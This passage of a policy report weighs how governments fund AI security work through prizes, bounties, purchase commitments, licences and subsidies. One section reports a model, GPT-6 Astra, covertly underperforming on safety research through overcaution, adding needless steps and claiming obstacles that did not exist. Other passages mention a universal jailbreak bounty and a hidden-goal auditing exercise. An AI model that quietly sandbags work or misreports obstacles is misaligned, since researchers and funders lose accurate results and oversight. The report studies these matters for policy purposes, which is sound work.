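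In June 2025, ARIA was offering £18 million for one team to lead the machine-learning part of the programme, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). By the end of the year, it had redirected its efforts from that part to the programme's mathematical tools. It has since shifted towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA's revised plan cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rebuilt a 16,000-line program that would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Presumably ARIA saw less need for a specialised team once general models could do so much of the engineering.

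An agency that had promised a prize for the original goal would have struggled to change course like this. But the flexibility makes the programme difficult to judge, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the first plan failed or became outdated. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now invites applications continuously and reviews them every quarter, and the agency may fund none in a given round. That limits its losses on weak proposals but makes planning harder for a research group that needs to hire.

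Governments can also employ researchers directly, as the AI Security Institute and CAISI do to test frontier models. This work suits a public laboratory because testers may need classified knowledge about weapons and shouldn't depend on a developer for their next contract. The $100 million a year that Congress considered for CAISI would have paid for this kind of work.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

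The best-documented prize in AI security is the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised it with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Teams had to build systems that could find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA (2024) announced $29.5 million in prizes. Seven of the 42 competing teams reached the final, and the top three won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

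*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers scored each system's ability to secure software. They planted flaws in real open-source programs, many of them important to infrastructure or healthcare. Most were new flaws inspired by old ones, so that an AI model couldn't recall the answer from its training data. A system earned up to two points for proving that it had found a flaw, by producing an input that made the program misbehave. It earned up to six for a repair that removed the flaw and left the program working. Later answers earned fewer points, down to half at the deadline.

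The organisers tested each repair against the inputs that all the teams had found, so a patch that blocked one particular crash but left the underlying flaw in place was likely to fail. Inaccurate submissions reduced a team's score only slightly, and a system that was right half the time lost about 6 per cent. The light penalty suited a contest meant to encourage experiments, but a volunteer who maintains free software would find it exhausting to deal with a system that was wrong so often.

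In the final, the systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. (Early coverage gave the total as 70, which DARPA later corrected.) They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for such flaws.

Teams found 86 per cent of the planted flaws in the final, up from 37 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. The prize money doesn't explain all of this improvement. Commercial AI models improved during the year, and Zhang and colleagues note that the semifinal confined the systems to a much more restrictive environment. The semifinal also accepted a repair only from a team that had found the flaw itself.

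The systems were cheap to run. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the cost of the final at $359,000, including $82,000 for AI models. That is about $152 per scored success, but it excludes the prizes and the time engineers spent building the systems.

The challenge combined a pull incentive with direct support. Each finalist received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for AI models, whether or not it won, which made it easier for university teams to compete. Teams had to release their systems as open-source software to accept a prize. That condition makes sense for a public funder because other defenders can use and improve the systems, though a private investor would rarely want it.

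After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million for work on real software. Each team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000. The agencies kept the remaining $570,000, which a grant programme would probably have spent.

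### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer to make many small payments for security flaws. Researchers bear the risk of finding nothing, and the payer has to specify which systems they may attack, what counts as a flaw and how much it will pay for each kind. DARPA puts payments at between hundreds and hundreds of thousands of dollars. Bounties work well for problems that a stranger can demonstrate, such as a crash or a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. They work less well for testing the protection of model weights as a whole, which can involve bribing staff or breaking into a data centre. No developer wants strangers attempting either, so hiring testers under contract is safer.

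AI developers have used bounties to test their safeguards. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype filter meant to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the filter on every test question. About 180 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it, and none found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. In February 2025 the company invited the public to attack a more usable version. Within a week four people had completed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

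The company paid $55,000 to learn that a safeguard it might have trusted could fail, which is good value. When nobody claims a bounty, as in the earlier round, the system may be secure, or the reward may have been too small to attract people who could break it.

AI tools also make it profitable for bounty hunters to submit hundreds of doubtful reports if each costs a few dollars to generate and a valid one earns $1,000. The recipient has to sort through them, so a bounty programme should either penalise false reports, as the AI Cyber Challenge did, or pay the people who check them.

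### Promises to buy

An advance market commitment could pay for the chip enclosure in the earlier example. Instead of offering a $333 million prize, the government could promise to buy 10,000 enclosures at about $33,300 above the cost of making each one. If it subsidised sales to data centres instead, the developer would earn money only when data centres chose to install the product. That would guard against paying for a device that passes a laboratory test but slows the chips so much that nobody wants it. However, demand might disappear if chip designs changed, so the developer would probably ask for a higher price or a guaranteed minimum order.

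Hardware suits this method because an independent laboratory can measure how long an enclosure resists attack and how much it slows the chips. The government would have to set the specification years ahead, perhaps before anyone knew which attacks would matter most. It would also need to make its promise legally binding, since a developer would put less trust in one that the next Congress could cancel.

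A government can also pay for better security through its ordinary purchasing, without creating a new fund. An agency that already buys AI services could require its suppliers to show that hired attackers, given 60 days and an ordinary employee's access, failed to copy a dummy file of model weights. If the extra security cost $100 million, a developer would have good reason to comply for a contract worth $150 million in profit before that expense, but would sell to other customers instead if the profit were only $50 million. The government has the most influence over suppliers that depend on its contracts, and the richest frontier developers may not be among them.

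### Gold Eagle

The main federal initiative on AI-discovered flaws in 2026 coordinates work on them rather than funding research. The White House (2026) set up this initiative, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, with existing government authorities and resources. According to The Record, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the part that receives reports. A second part, a hub called VINTS, helps check, rank and securely share the reports so that the software's owners can release fixes.

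Coordination is useful when several teams with similar AI tools may find the same flaw in the same week, but it doesn't provide engineers to write the patches. A company also takes a risk when it reports an unrepaired flaw, because the report would be valuable to a thief or to a government's own hackers. The scheme's success therefore depends on whether industry trusts it enough to share, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's alert from September, describes state and private schemes that appeared alongside the federal one and that companies can use instead.

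The time between the discovery of a serious flaw and the day most users have installed the fix would be a better measure of Gold Eagle's value than the number of reports it receives.

### Would companies have done the work anyway?

AI developers now search for software flaws on a large scale at their own expense. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 200 vetted organisations access to its Mythos model through Project Glasswing. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* reports that the model found thousands of flaws, including 271 in one version of the Firefox browser. The AI Cyber Challenge and its bonus round together uncovered about 100 real flaws. If Glasswing would have happened anyway, a similar public prize today might add little.

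The public money bought some things that Glasswing does not provide. DARPA's contest began almost three years earlier, and its systems are open to anyone, including a hospital or a small software project that no AI company has vetted. The finalists' tools are also far cheaper to use than the big AI companies' products, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The employee it quotes on the cost of using Claude works for a finalist team and has an interest in the comparison, but a cost of $152 per success supports it. Maintainers had independently found and patched only one of the 18 real flaws from the final, so most of the others might have stayed open for some time.

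OpenAI's donation to the Alignment Project is harder to interpret because it may have increased total funding for safety research or only replaced work that the company would have sponsored directly. Even if it was a replacement, an outside institute now helps choose the projects. That may matter more than the amount if a developer would rather not fund research into its own weaknesses.

These figures measure money spent, flaws found and patches written, not a reduction in risk. Fixing 100 flaws may prevent many attacks or none, depending on how many others remain and which ones attackers would have found. The prizes come to about $300,000 for each of the roughly 100 real flaws, and that figure falls with every further flaw the systems find. To estimate the benefit, a funder would need something like a comparison of successful attacks on projects that received help and on similar projects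 that did not. DARPA could have run such a comparison cheaply by choosing some of the projects at random.

Most of the Alignment Project's grants are less than a year old, and there is no accepted measure of the risk they are meant to reduce.

### Good tools that nobody uses

The winning systems have spread slowly among the organisations DARPA most wanted to protect. Theori, the company that came third, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators didn't understand how the tools would fit their equipment, others thought their own staff were enough, and some wanted help but couldn't get permission.

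The contest's design contributed to the problem. Competitors had built systems to find planted flaws and send data to a scoring program. Real users needed clear written reports, and many had equipment whose source code was unavailable. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, built an entirely new system to examine medical devices. The project became the most successful partnership so far, with the Department of Health and Human Services bringing in healthcare providers and their suppliers.

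A funder can respond by paying for adoption, as DARPA's bonus round did on a small scale. It can also focus on components that many products share. A fix to a widely used open-source library will eventually reach equipment made by companies that don't know about the contest, if those companies issue updates.

### Goals that are hard to put in a contract

DARPA could write a workable scoring rule because a program either crashes or does not. A prize for a safe model would have the same problem as a licence requirement, because a list of requests that the model must refuse does not cover other dangers. Keeping the list secret would stop developers from training on it, but a model might still behave well only when it recognised a test.

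Funders could plant the problem themselves, as DARPA has done, by training a model to pursue a hidden goal and paying whichever team discovers it. Anthropic researchers ran a similar exercise in 2025, and three of four teams found the goal. The contract is simple because the payer knows the right answer in advance. But a planted goal may be easier to detect than one that arose by accident during training.

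Grants do not require a precise target, so they are the better choice for research on loss of control. But the funder has to rely on expert opinion to decide whether a project succeeded.

### Discoveries that help attackers

A flaw is useful to an attacker until enough people have repaired it. PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites, provided a test of this in October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz, working with OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, had found two critical flaws in August. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker take over a server without a password in some circumstances.

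The finders and the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, planned to keep the details secret until patches were ready. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* describes how that plan failed. On 20 October the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online. That evening the foundation brought the release forward to 14:00 the next day, but about half an hour later Calif mistakenly published a video of its working attack. By the time the patches came out, more than 100 internet addresses had sent traffic from tools named after the flaws. Some of it was probably defensive, since about a third of the traffic Fastly recorded up to the following afternoon was labelled defensive by its senders. Amazon had already seen an attempted attack on 17 October and could not say how the attacker had learned of the flaws.

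The damage seems to have been smaller than people feared. About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* found reports of millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, because the attack was harder to carry out in practice than in a demonstration. The number of confirmed break-ins may rise, since such cases usually emerge weeks or months afterwards, according to a security specialist in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*.

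The main shortage was of people to fix bugs. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, the foundation had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. They had known about the underlying problem for two years but had not thought it urgent, and had struggled to find a fix that would not break other people's extensions. About 73 per cent of PHP installations were also running versions that were no longer supported.

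Spending public money only on finding flaws could therefore make matters worse for a while. Ten more engineers for PHP at $200,000 each would cost $2 million a year, about 7 per cent of the AI Cyber Challenge's prize budget. Funding maintainers directly, or withholding part of a finder's reward until a patch is available, would narrow the gap between discovery and repair. Neither measure would have prevented Calif's mistake with the video or would make the owner of an abandoned website install an update.

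The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026 raised the same problem on a much larger scale. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They had told the US government but withheld their methods. The companies said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency, NIST, designed to resist quantum computers.

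The National Security Agency (NSA) asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Axios reported that the request also went to Google and that it was unclear which companies had complied, according to a Turkish summary, *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*. The NSA did not immediately comment. OpenAI and Anthropic argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

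Their argument is strong if rivals are only months behind, because a pause would give defenders little time, but it is weaker if rivals are years behind. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* gives the start of 2031 as the American and British target for replacing vulnerable encryption, and notes that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. A delay of two or three years could protect a great deal. But the discoveries have also sped up the replacement. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic brought theirs forward to the first half of 2027.

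Defenders were also fortunate that replacement standards already existed, whereas PHP's users had no substitute ready. Researchers had known since the 1990s that a quantum computer could break common encryption, and governments had supported work on alternatives long before anyone could build such a machine.

Many grants encourage prompt publication, and the AI Cyber Challenge required teams to publish their tools. Before funding research on attacks, a public funder needs to settle who may see a dangerous result, who decides when to publish it, and whether the researchers will still be paid if it cannot be published.

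### Research by AI that quietly falls short

AI models may soon do much of the work that public money buys, and a funder may not notice when the work is bad. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did less than it could on safety research without telling the user. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's account, in which researchers noticed Astra adding needless steps, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist.

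OpenAI then ran a controlled comparison, which IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes. Researchers used coding tasks with identical technical content and changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that each task looked like either safety research or research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16 per cent in the capability version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

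Open refusals explained little of the gap, which was still 5 percentage points without them. The gap was 4.7 points after the researchers removed the cases in which Astra's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help. It shrank to 0.75 points only when they also removed every case in which the reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation and found no evidence of a deliberate plan to obstruct safety work.

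Some safety research looks alarming out of context because it can involve training a model to evade a monitor. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon suggested that Astra was merely uncomfortable with such tasks. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that an aligned model would tell the user that it didn't want to help. That seems right from a funder's point of view, because a hidden refusal can lead a team to conclude that a promising method does not work, while an open one only delays the work by an afternoon.

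The result comes from one model, and the tasks may not resemble a typical grant project. If the gap carried over, £1 million spent on Astra's safety research would buy about as much as £625,000 spent on its other research. Prizes offer some protection, since an entrant whose model did poor work would be less likely to win. Grants, which pay for most of the research on loss of control, lack this protection. A funder could require recipients to repeat a sample of their failed experiments with a different company's model. At OpenAI, one researcher's project on sabotage by models made no progress for days with Astra, but moved quickly after the researcher switched to another model.

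## What economic models say about permission and payment

A developer with good security research in front of it still has to decide how much to spend on using it. Suppose it chooses a level of safety effort s, which costs c(s). A disaster would do harm H, and the probability of one, p(s), falls as effort rises. The developer itself would bear only a share L of the harm. It therefore minimises

c(s) + L p(s) H,

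and adds effort until the last unit costs as much as it saves the company:

c′(s) = −L p′(s) H.

The primes mark rates of change, and p′ is negative because effort reduces the risk. Society bears all of the harm, so it wants effort to continue until

c′(s) = −p′(s) H.

If the government pays a fraction f of the cost, the developer's condition becomes (1 − f) c′(s) = −L p′(s) H. That matches society's condition only when f = 1 − L. A developer that would bear 1 per cent of the harm needs a 99 per cent subsidy on its last unit of effort.

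Suppose that the company in the earlier example, whose training run has a 1 per cent chance of doing $500 billion of damage, can reduce that risk to 1% × e^(−x/100) by spending x million dollars on safety. The first dollar prevents $50 of expected damage but saves a company with L = 0.01 only 50 cents, so the company spends nothing. A 20 per cent tax credit would not change this, since the company would still pay 80 cents to save 50, and any subsidy below half would fail for the same reason. With a 99 per cent subsidy, the company spends $391 million, which is the right amount for society, and the risk falls to 0.02 per cent. The government pays $387 million of the bill.

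The right subsidy rate depends only on L, so officials can leave the choice of precautions to the company's engineers and don't need to know which ones work or what they cost. But if the company pays only one cent of each dollar spent, it has little reason to look for a cheaper supplier, and it is even more tempted than under a tax credit to relabel ordinary work as work that qualifies for the subsidy.

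A licence could require the $391 million of precautions at almost no cost to the taxpayer, but to choose that figure officials would have to know the risk, the harm and how quickly precautions reduce either. If precautions worked five times as fast as officials thought, the right amount would be $110 million and the company would waste most of the other $281 million. If they worked half as fast, the right amount would be $644 million and the licence would require too little.

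### Paying afterwards or complying beforehand

The size of L comes largely from the law on accidents. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, compared liability with a safety standard that companies must meet before they start. A company with assets y that does harm h, and has a probability q of facing a lawsuit, expects to pay q × min(h, y). Its share of the harm is therefore

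L = q × min(h, y) ÷ h.

A company worth $50 billion can pay for at most a tenth of the damage from a $500 billion disaster. If the victims also have only a one-in-ten chance of tracing the disaster to its model, L is 0.01. For a $10 billion accident clearly caused by its model, L is 1, and the threat of a lawsuit is enough without a subsidy. The 99 per cent subsidy therefore applies only to the largest disasters, particularly those that are hard to trace.

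Customers and staff can also raise L. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out that careless companies can lose sales and reputation, and that many of their employees care about the consequences of their work. They expect the threat of lost sales to have a weak effect for advanced AI because buyers can't easily tell how safe a model is. They also note that the race between developers matters less if being first brings little advantage, as in many industries.

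The great advantage of liability in Shavell's model is that each company knows how much harm it could do and adjusts its precautions to match. The regulator knows only the range of potential harm across companies, so it sets one standard suited to the average. Safer companies then take too many precautions and more dangerous ones take too few.

Shavell illustrates the trade-off with companies that could each do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. The best uniform standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than this standard if companies have $80,000 in assets and a 90 per cent chance of being sued, or $70,000 and a 65 per cent chance. In these two cases, combining liability with a lower standard, of $70 and $76 respectively, does better still, because liability makes the more dangerous companies spend more than the standard requires. At $60,000 and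 50 per cent, the standard does better than liability, which is too weak to add anything to it.

A companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether they can escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For catastrophic harm from a frontier model, companies would be so far from able to pay that the second factor strongly favours prior regulation. The usual drawback of a uniform standard is also smaller here, since an agency reviewing perhaps 15 training runs a year could set separate conditions for each. Administrative costs favour liability, because courts act only after someone is harmed, but a few dozen officials cost very little compared with a disaster.

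It is harder to judge whether differences in knowledge favour liability or regulation. Developers know their own models better, which favours liability, but an agency may know more about what an attacker could do with one. In an extension of his economic model, Shavell lets the regulator know part of the potential harm that companies do not, and the case for regulation is stronger if companies underestimate it. He has to assume that the regulator can't just tell them, which is often unrealistic but fits classified knowledge about weapons rather well.

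Compulsory insurance or a large bond could reverse the result by raising the amount a company can pay. Better methods of tracing an attack to a model could also reverse it. But no single insurer could cover a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars, and nobody would be left to sue after the very worst outcomes.

### Ordering a quantity or naming a price

A licence condition resembles an order for a fixed quantity of safety, and a subsidy resembles a price. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked which a government should use when it doesn't know a producer's costs. With perfect information, both achieve the same result. With uncertainty, an order fixes the amount of safety but not its cost. If the government sets a price instead, producers supply safety until the last unit costs that much, so the amount depends on their costs.

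Suppose officials expect the tenth week of safety testing to cost $10 million and to be worth $10 million. Each further week costs $2 million more than the one before, and a company's actual costs may be $4 million a week higher or lower. The officials can order ten weeks or offer $10 million for every week of testing. Under the offer, a company with high costs stops after eight weeks and one with low costs continues to twelve.

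If the value of a week falls by only $0.5 million from one week to the next, this flexibility is useful, and the offer does better than the order by $3 million on average. If the value falls by $5 million a week, the company that stops at eight has left out testing worth up to $20 million a week. The order is then $6 million better. In general,

advantage of a price = σ² (C″ − |B″|) ÷ (2 C″²),

where σ² is the variance of the uncertain cost, C″ is how steeply the cost of another unit rises, and |B″| is how steeply its benefit falls. Uncertainty about the benefit drops out of the formula if it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs, because it doesn't affect what the producer does.

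Weitzman's extreme case is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight would be efficient in a narrow sense, but if too few planes came, people would die. Protecting model weights is probably similar. Security that would stop a criminal may be nearly worthless against a foreign intelligence service, so the benefit rises steeply around the level that keeps such a service out. In ordinary software, by contrast, the hundredth repair may be worth about as much as the ninety-ninth. That favours requiring weight protection and paying people to find software flaws.

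This argument for a requirement weakens if officials don't know where the critical level is. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 50 weeks of work. Each extra week in that range then has the same chance of being the decisive one, and so the same expected benefit, which makes a price work better than a requirement. Research that located the critical level would strengthen the case for a licence.

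Weitzman also observes that some things are hard to measure but easy to judge as pass or fail. Nobody can record how much pollution seeps from an open-pit mine, but an inspector can see whether the mine has installed the right equipment. Similarly, an inspector can check whether a developer encrypts its model weights, but a payment per unit of safety would require a way to measure safety.

Weitzman's result depends on the government choosing a single price and keeping it for some time. Kaplow and Shavell (2002) reject that restriction in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*. They propose a tax that matches the expected harm at every quantity, and prove that it beats a quantity limit even when the harm is uncertain. A quantity limit is equivalent to a crude tax that is zero up to some level and infinite beyond it.

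For the training run above, Kaplow and Shavell's tax would be $5 billion if the company took no precautions and $100 million if it spent $391 million on them. The company would choose the right amount of precaution without a subsidy. It could also afford the tax, whereas it could not pay $500 billion in damages after a disaster. But Kaplow and Shavell assume that the state can observe what the company emits and estimate the harm. Nobody can directly measure the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, and an agency that could estimate it well enough to set the tax could also run a good licensing system.

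Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that the original rule still holds when several jurisdictions pollute each other and act strategically, provided their uncertainties are independent. Each jurisdiction still compares the slopes of its own costs and benefits. This is mildly reassuring for a country acting alone, but the model is about pollution and doesn't include a race for a prize.

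### When cheaper computing makes AI more dangerous

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put the race at the centre. Two developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning the prize is its share of total performance, and a disaster destroys the prize and hurts both. The two outputs are

performance = B × (computing for performance)^β,

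safety = A × (computing for safety)^α × performance^(−θ).

Safety here means the chance of avoiding a disaster. The number θ measures how much harder safety becomes to achieve as systems grow more capable. A high θ means a heavy "safety tax", the extra cost of building a safe system rather than an equally capable unsafe one.

If a developer doubles both uses of computing, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, the factor is 0.71, so more computing makes a disaster more likely. When θ is 0.5, the factor is 1.19, so safety improves. Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical developers, raising the price of computing improves safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. A tax on chips would therefore help in the first case, where θ is 2, and do harm in the second, where θ is 0.5. They cite a 2022 experiment in which helpfulness and harmlessness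 improved similarly as language models grew. This is some evidence for the second case, though refusing harmful requests is only a small part of making a powerful system safe.

Subsidies can lower or raise the risk of disaster, depending on their size. If one developer gets computing cheaply enough, the risk falls towards zero, because its rival can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety. A modest subsidy can raise the risk by making the race between them closer. When Jensen and colleagues modelled halving the price of computing for one of two developers, the best policy was to subsidise neither if safety was hard to combine with performance.

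Subsidizing the more careful developer doesn't always help either. If it differs from its rival only in expecting to lose more from a disaster, subsidizing the careless rival often does more good. The careless developer then gains a lead and feels less pressure to race, and the careful one doesn't cut many corners to catch up. Subsidizing the careful developer can be better if the two disagree enough about how difficult safety is, at least when only the winner's system can cause a disaster.

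The result about very large subsidies depends on the prize having a fixed size. A developer that valued better performance for its own sake, or could earn more from it, would keep improving performance after its rival gave up. The model also has no entry or exit, and Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer for many sets of values but did not prove them. Most importantly for research incentives, the subsidy covers computing of any kind. Jensen and colleagues leave for later work a discount in return for a promised level of safety, which would be much closer to paying for security research.

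### What the market will pay for

The race matters less for everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. These failures quickly lose somebody money, so L is fairly high. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, which bear the cost of accidents. Both the provider and the firms can pay for more safety training, and the provider gains from safety only through the access fees it negotiates.

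Competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. The provider may spend too little, because its work makes every customer's product safer but bargaining gives it only part of the gain. Competition does not always raise total safety spending, since it also reduces the profits that the firms have to protect.

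Tsoy's model implies that subsidizing safety work at the provider may not make the product safer, because firms can respond by doing less themselves. Suppose each firm wants 100 units of safety training, gets 60 from the provider and adds 40 itself. If a subsidy raises the provider's contribution to 80, each firm adds only 20. The product is no safer, and the firms have saved money at public expense. Safety improves only if the subsidy goes to the firms or raises the provider's contribution above 100.

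A minimum standard avoids this problem if it applies to the finished product and is higher than what firms would choose. In the model, such a standard never reduces safety spending, but a strict one may lead firms not to use AI at all, and a strict standard for the provider may drive it out of business. Tsoy notes that earlier work with one provider and one firm found that a weak standard could backfire. The results differ because the models treat costs, competition and bargaining differently, so relying on either result without evidence on those points would be unwise.

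Tsoy's economic model excludes catastrophic risk, and it assumes perfect enforcement and AI that isn't capable enough to let one firm drive out its competitors. Excluding catastrophic risk limits its relevance to training licences the most, because a travel agency, for example, has little reason to pay for a chatbot that can't help a stranger make a pathogen, though it will pay for one that doesn't embarrass it.

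### Paying the inspectors

The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would leave testing to independent verification organisations, and a government would need to give them a reason to do it well. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways of paying private regulators. In the paper's model, good inspection costs a regulator 1 unit more than poor inspection and catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, while poor inspection catches nobody. Companies can see which kind of inspection a regulator provides, but the government can't. Companies behave safely only when the inspection is good.

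Under a "bounty incentive", the regulator earns 1.2 units for each unsafe company it catches. An effective regulator deters companies from being unsafe, so it catches none and loses 1 unit, while an ineffective regulator breaks even. Regulators therefore learn to be ineffective, and companies become unsafe again.

Under a "vigilant incentive" the government pays 1.2 units to every regulator but takes the money back if the regulator misses unsafe behaviour. The good regulator now makes 0.2 units and the poor one makes nothing. The payment has to exceed

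(extra cost of good inspection) ÷ (1 − d²),

where d is the chance that a poor inspection catches an unsafe company. At d = 0 the minimum is 1 unit, and at d = 0.5 it is 1.33, because a poor regulator keeps its payment more often.

Bounties fail in this model because companies see how good the inspector is before they act. If companies could not see this and stayed unsafe regardless, a bounty above 1.67 units would make good inspection profitable. This may be why bug bounties work, since a software flaw does not disappear when a skilled researcher starts looking for it.

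Vigilant payments work only if the government sometimes discovers what the regulators missed. Otherwise they become a flat fee, and regulators can save money by inspecting poorly. The FRONTIER Act's power to revoke a verifier's licence could serve the same purpose if officials used it when a verifier missed dangers as well as when its methods were outdated.

Bova and colleagues also found that detecting unsafe behaviour too reliably can reduce welfare. If skipping precautions makes development much faster at little risk, society may be better off when companies skip them, and strict inspection prevents this. A detection rate of about 0.6 gave the best balance. Direct government inspection at the same rate eliminated unsafe behaviour wherever safety was better for society, but it also slowed companies where it was not, and lost much more welfare in doing so. When harm to outsiders reached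 about a fifth of the benefit of having the technology early, private regulation did much more good and excessive regulation was less of a concern.

### How much to spend

None of these models gives a total budget. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the roughly $10 million value that American agencies put on preventing a death. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of dying is worth $100,000, more than a year's economic output per person. He also notes that Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

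Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes a one-off 1 per cent risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the ten years, which still leaves a risk of 0.67 per cent. With an initial risk of 0.5 per cent, the best annual spending is 8.3 per cent of GDP. These results give no weight to future generations. Including one generation as large as the present population raises the 15.8 per cent to 29.5 per cent.

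Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. On average, the simulations justified spending 8.1 per cent of GDP. Of the simulations, 65.1 per cent justified spending at least 1 per cent, but 33.1 per cent justified spending nothing.

The answer is zero when

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1.

Effectiveness is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, and willingness to pay is the value of removing all of that risk, measured in years of GDP. The baseline product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6, which is below 1, so the first dollar would not be worth spending. An initial risk of 0.1 per cent would also bring the product below 1.

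The effectiveness of safety spending is the weakest input because there is no data on it. One per cent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, nearly 10,000 times the prize budget of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, and no one has tried to spend close to that much on AI safety. Because there are so few experienced researchers, the first few billion dollars might help a great deal and the next hundred billion very little. Jones says he can't give an exact figure, according to Gilson (2026). His estimates are good evidence that AI safety deserves far more than tens of millions of dollars, but they give little support for any particular percentage of GDP.

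The models also give no reason to prefer research over licensing. The 4 per cent that Americans "spent" on Covid-19 was mostly lost economic activity, so the cost of delaying a training run could count towards the same budget. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue for safety research. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, the tax itself helps only if θ is above α/β, though the research it funds might reduce θ by making safety easier.

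### When research replaces a licence and when it supports one

Licences and payments are substitutes when both cover the same precaution and an inspector can check whether the developer has taken it. Once a licence requires a developer to encrypt its weights, a subsidy for encryption mostly changes who pays for it, though it may keep a small developer in the market.

Research on testing improves the licensing decision itself. Suppose a safe training run is worth $1 billion to society and a dangerous one costs it $20 billion on average. With a weak assessment, officials refuse 60 per cent of dangerous runs and 20 per cent of safe ones, while with a strong assessment they refuse 90 per cent of dangerous runs and 5 per cent of safe ones. The table gives the average value of a proposed run under these invented figures.

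| Share of runs that are dangerous | No licence | Licence with weak assessment | Licence with strong assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | −$50 million | $360 million | $803 million |
| 0.5 per cent | $895 million | $756 million | $935 million |

In the first row, better assessment is worth $443 million a run, or more than $6 billion a year if developers propose 15 runs annually. Most of that value depends on the power to refuse permission. Without that power, a developer that bears 1 per cent of the harm can go ahead despite an alarming result, because it risks $200 million of its own money and may expect to earn more.

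The second row assumes that research produces a safer way to train models and that developers adopt it because it is cheap. A licence with a weak assessment then does more harm than good, because officials refuse many safe runs to catch very few dangerous ones. Even with a strong assessment, the licence adds a net benefit of only $40 million a run. Government funding for better tests therefore makes a licence more useful, while funding for safer methods may make it unnecessary, but only if the methods are cheap enough for developers in a race to adopt voluntarily.

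## Whether a regulator can identify and measure a frontier training run

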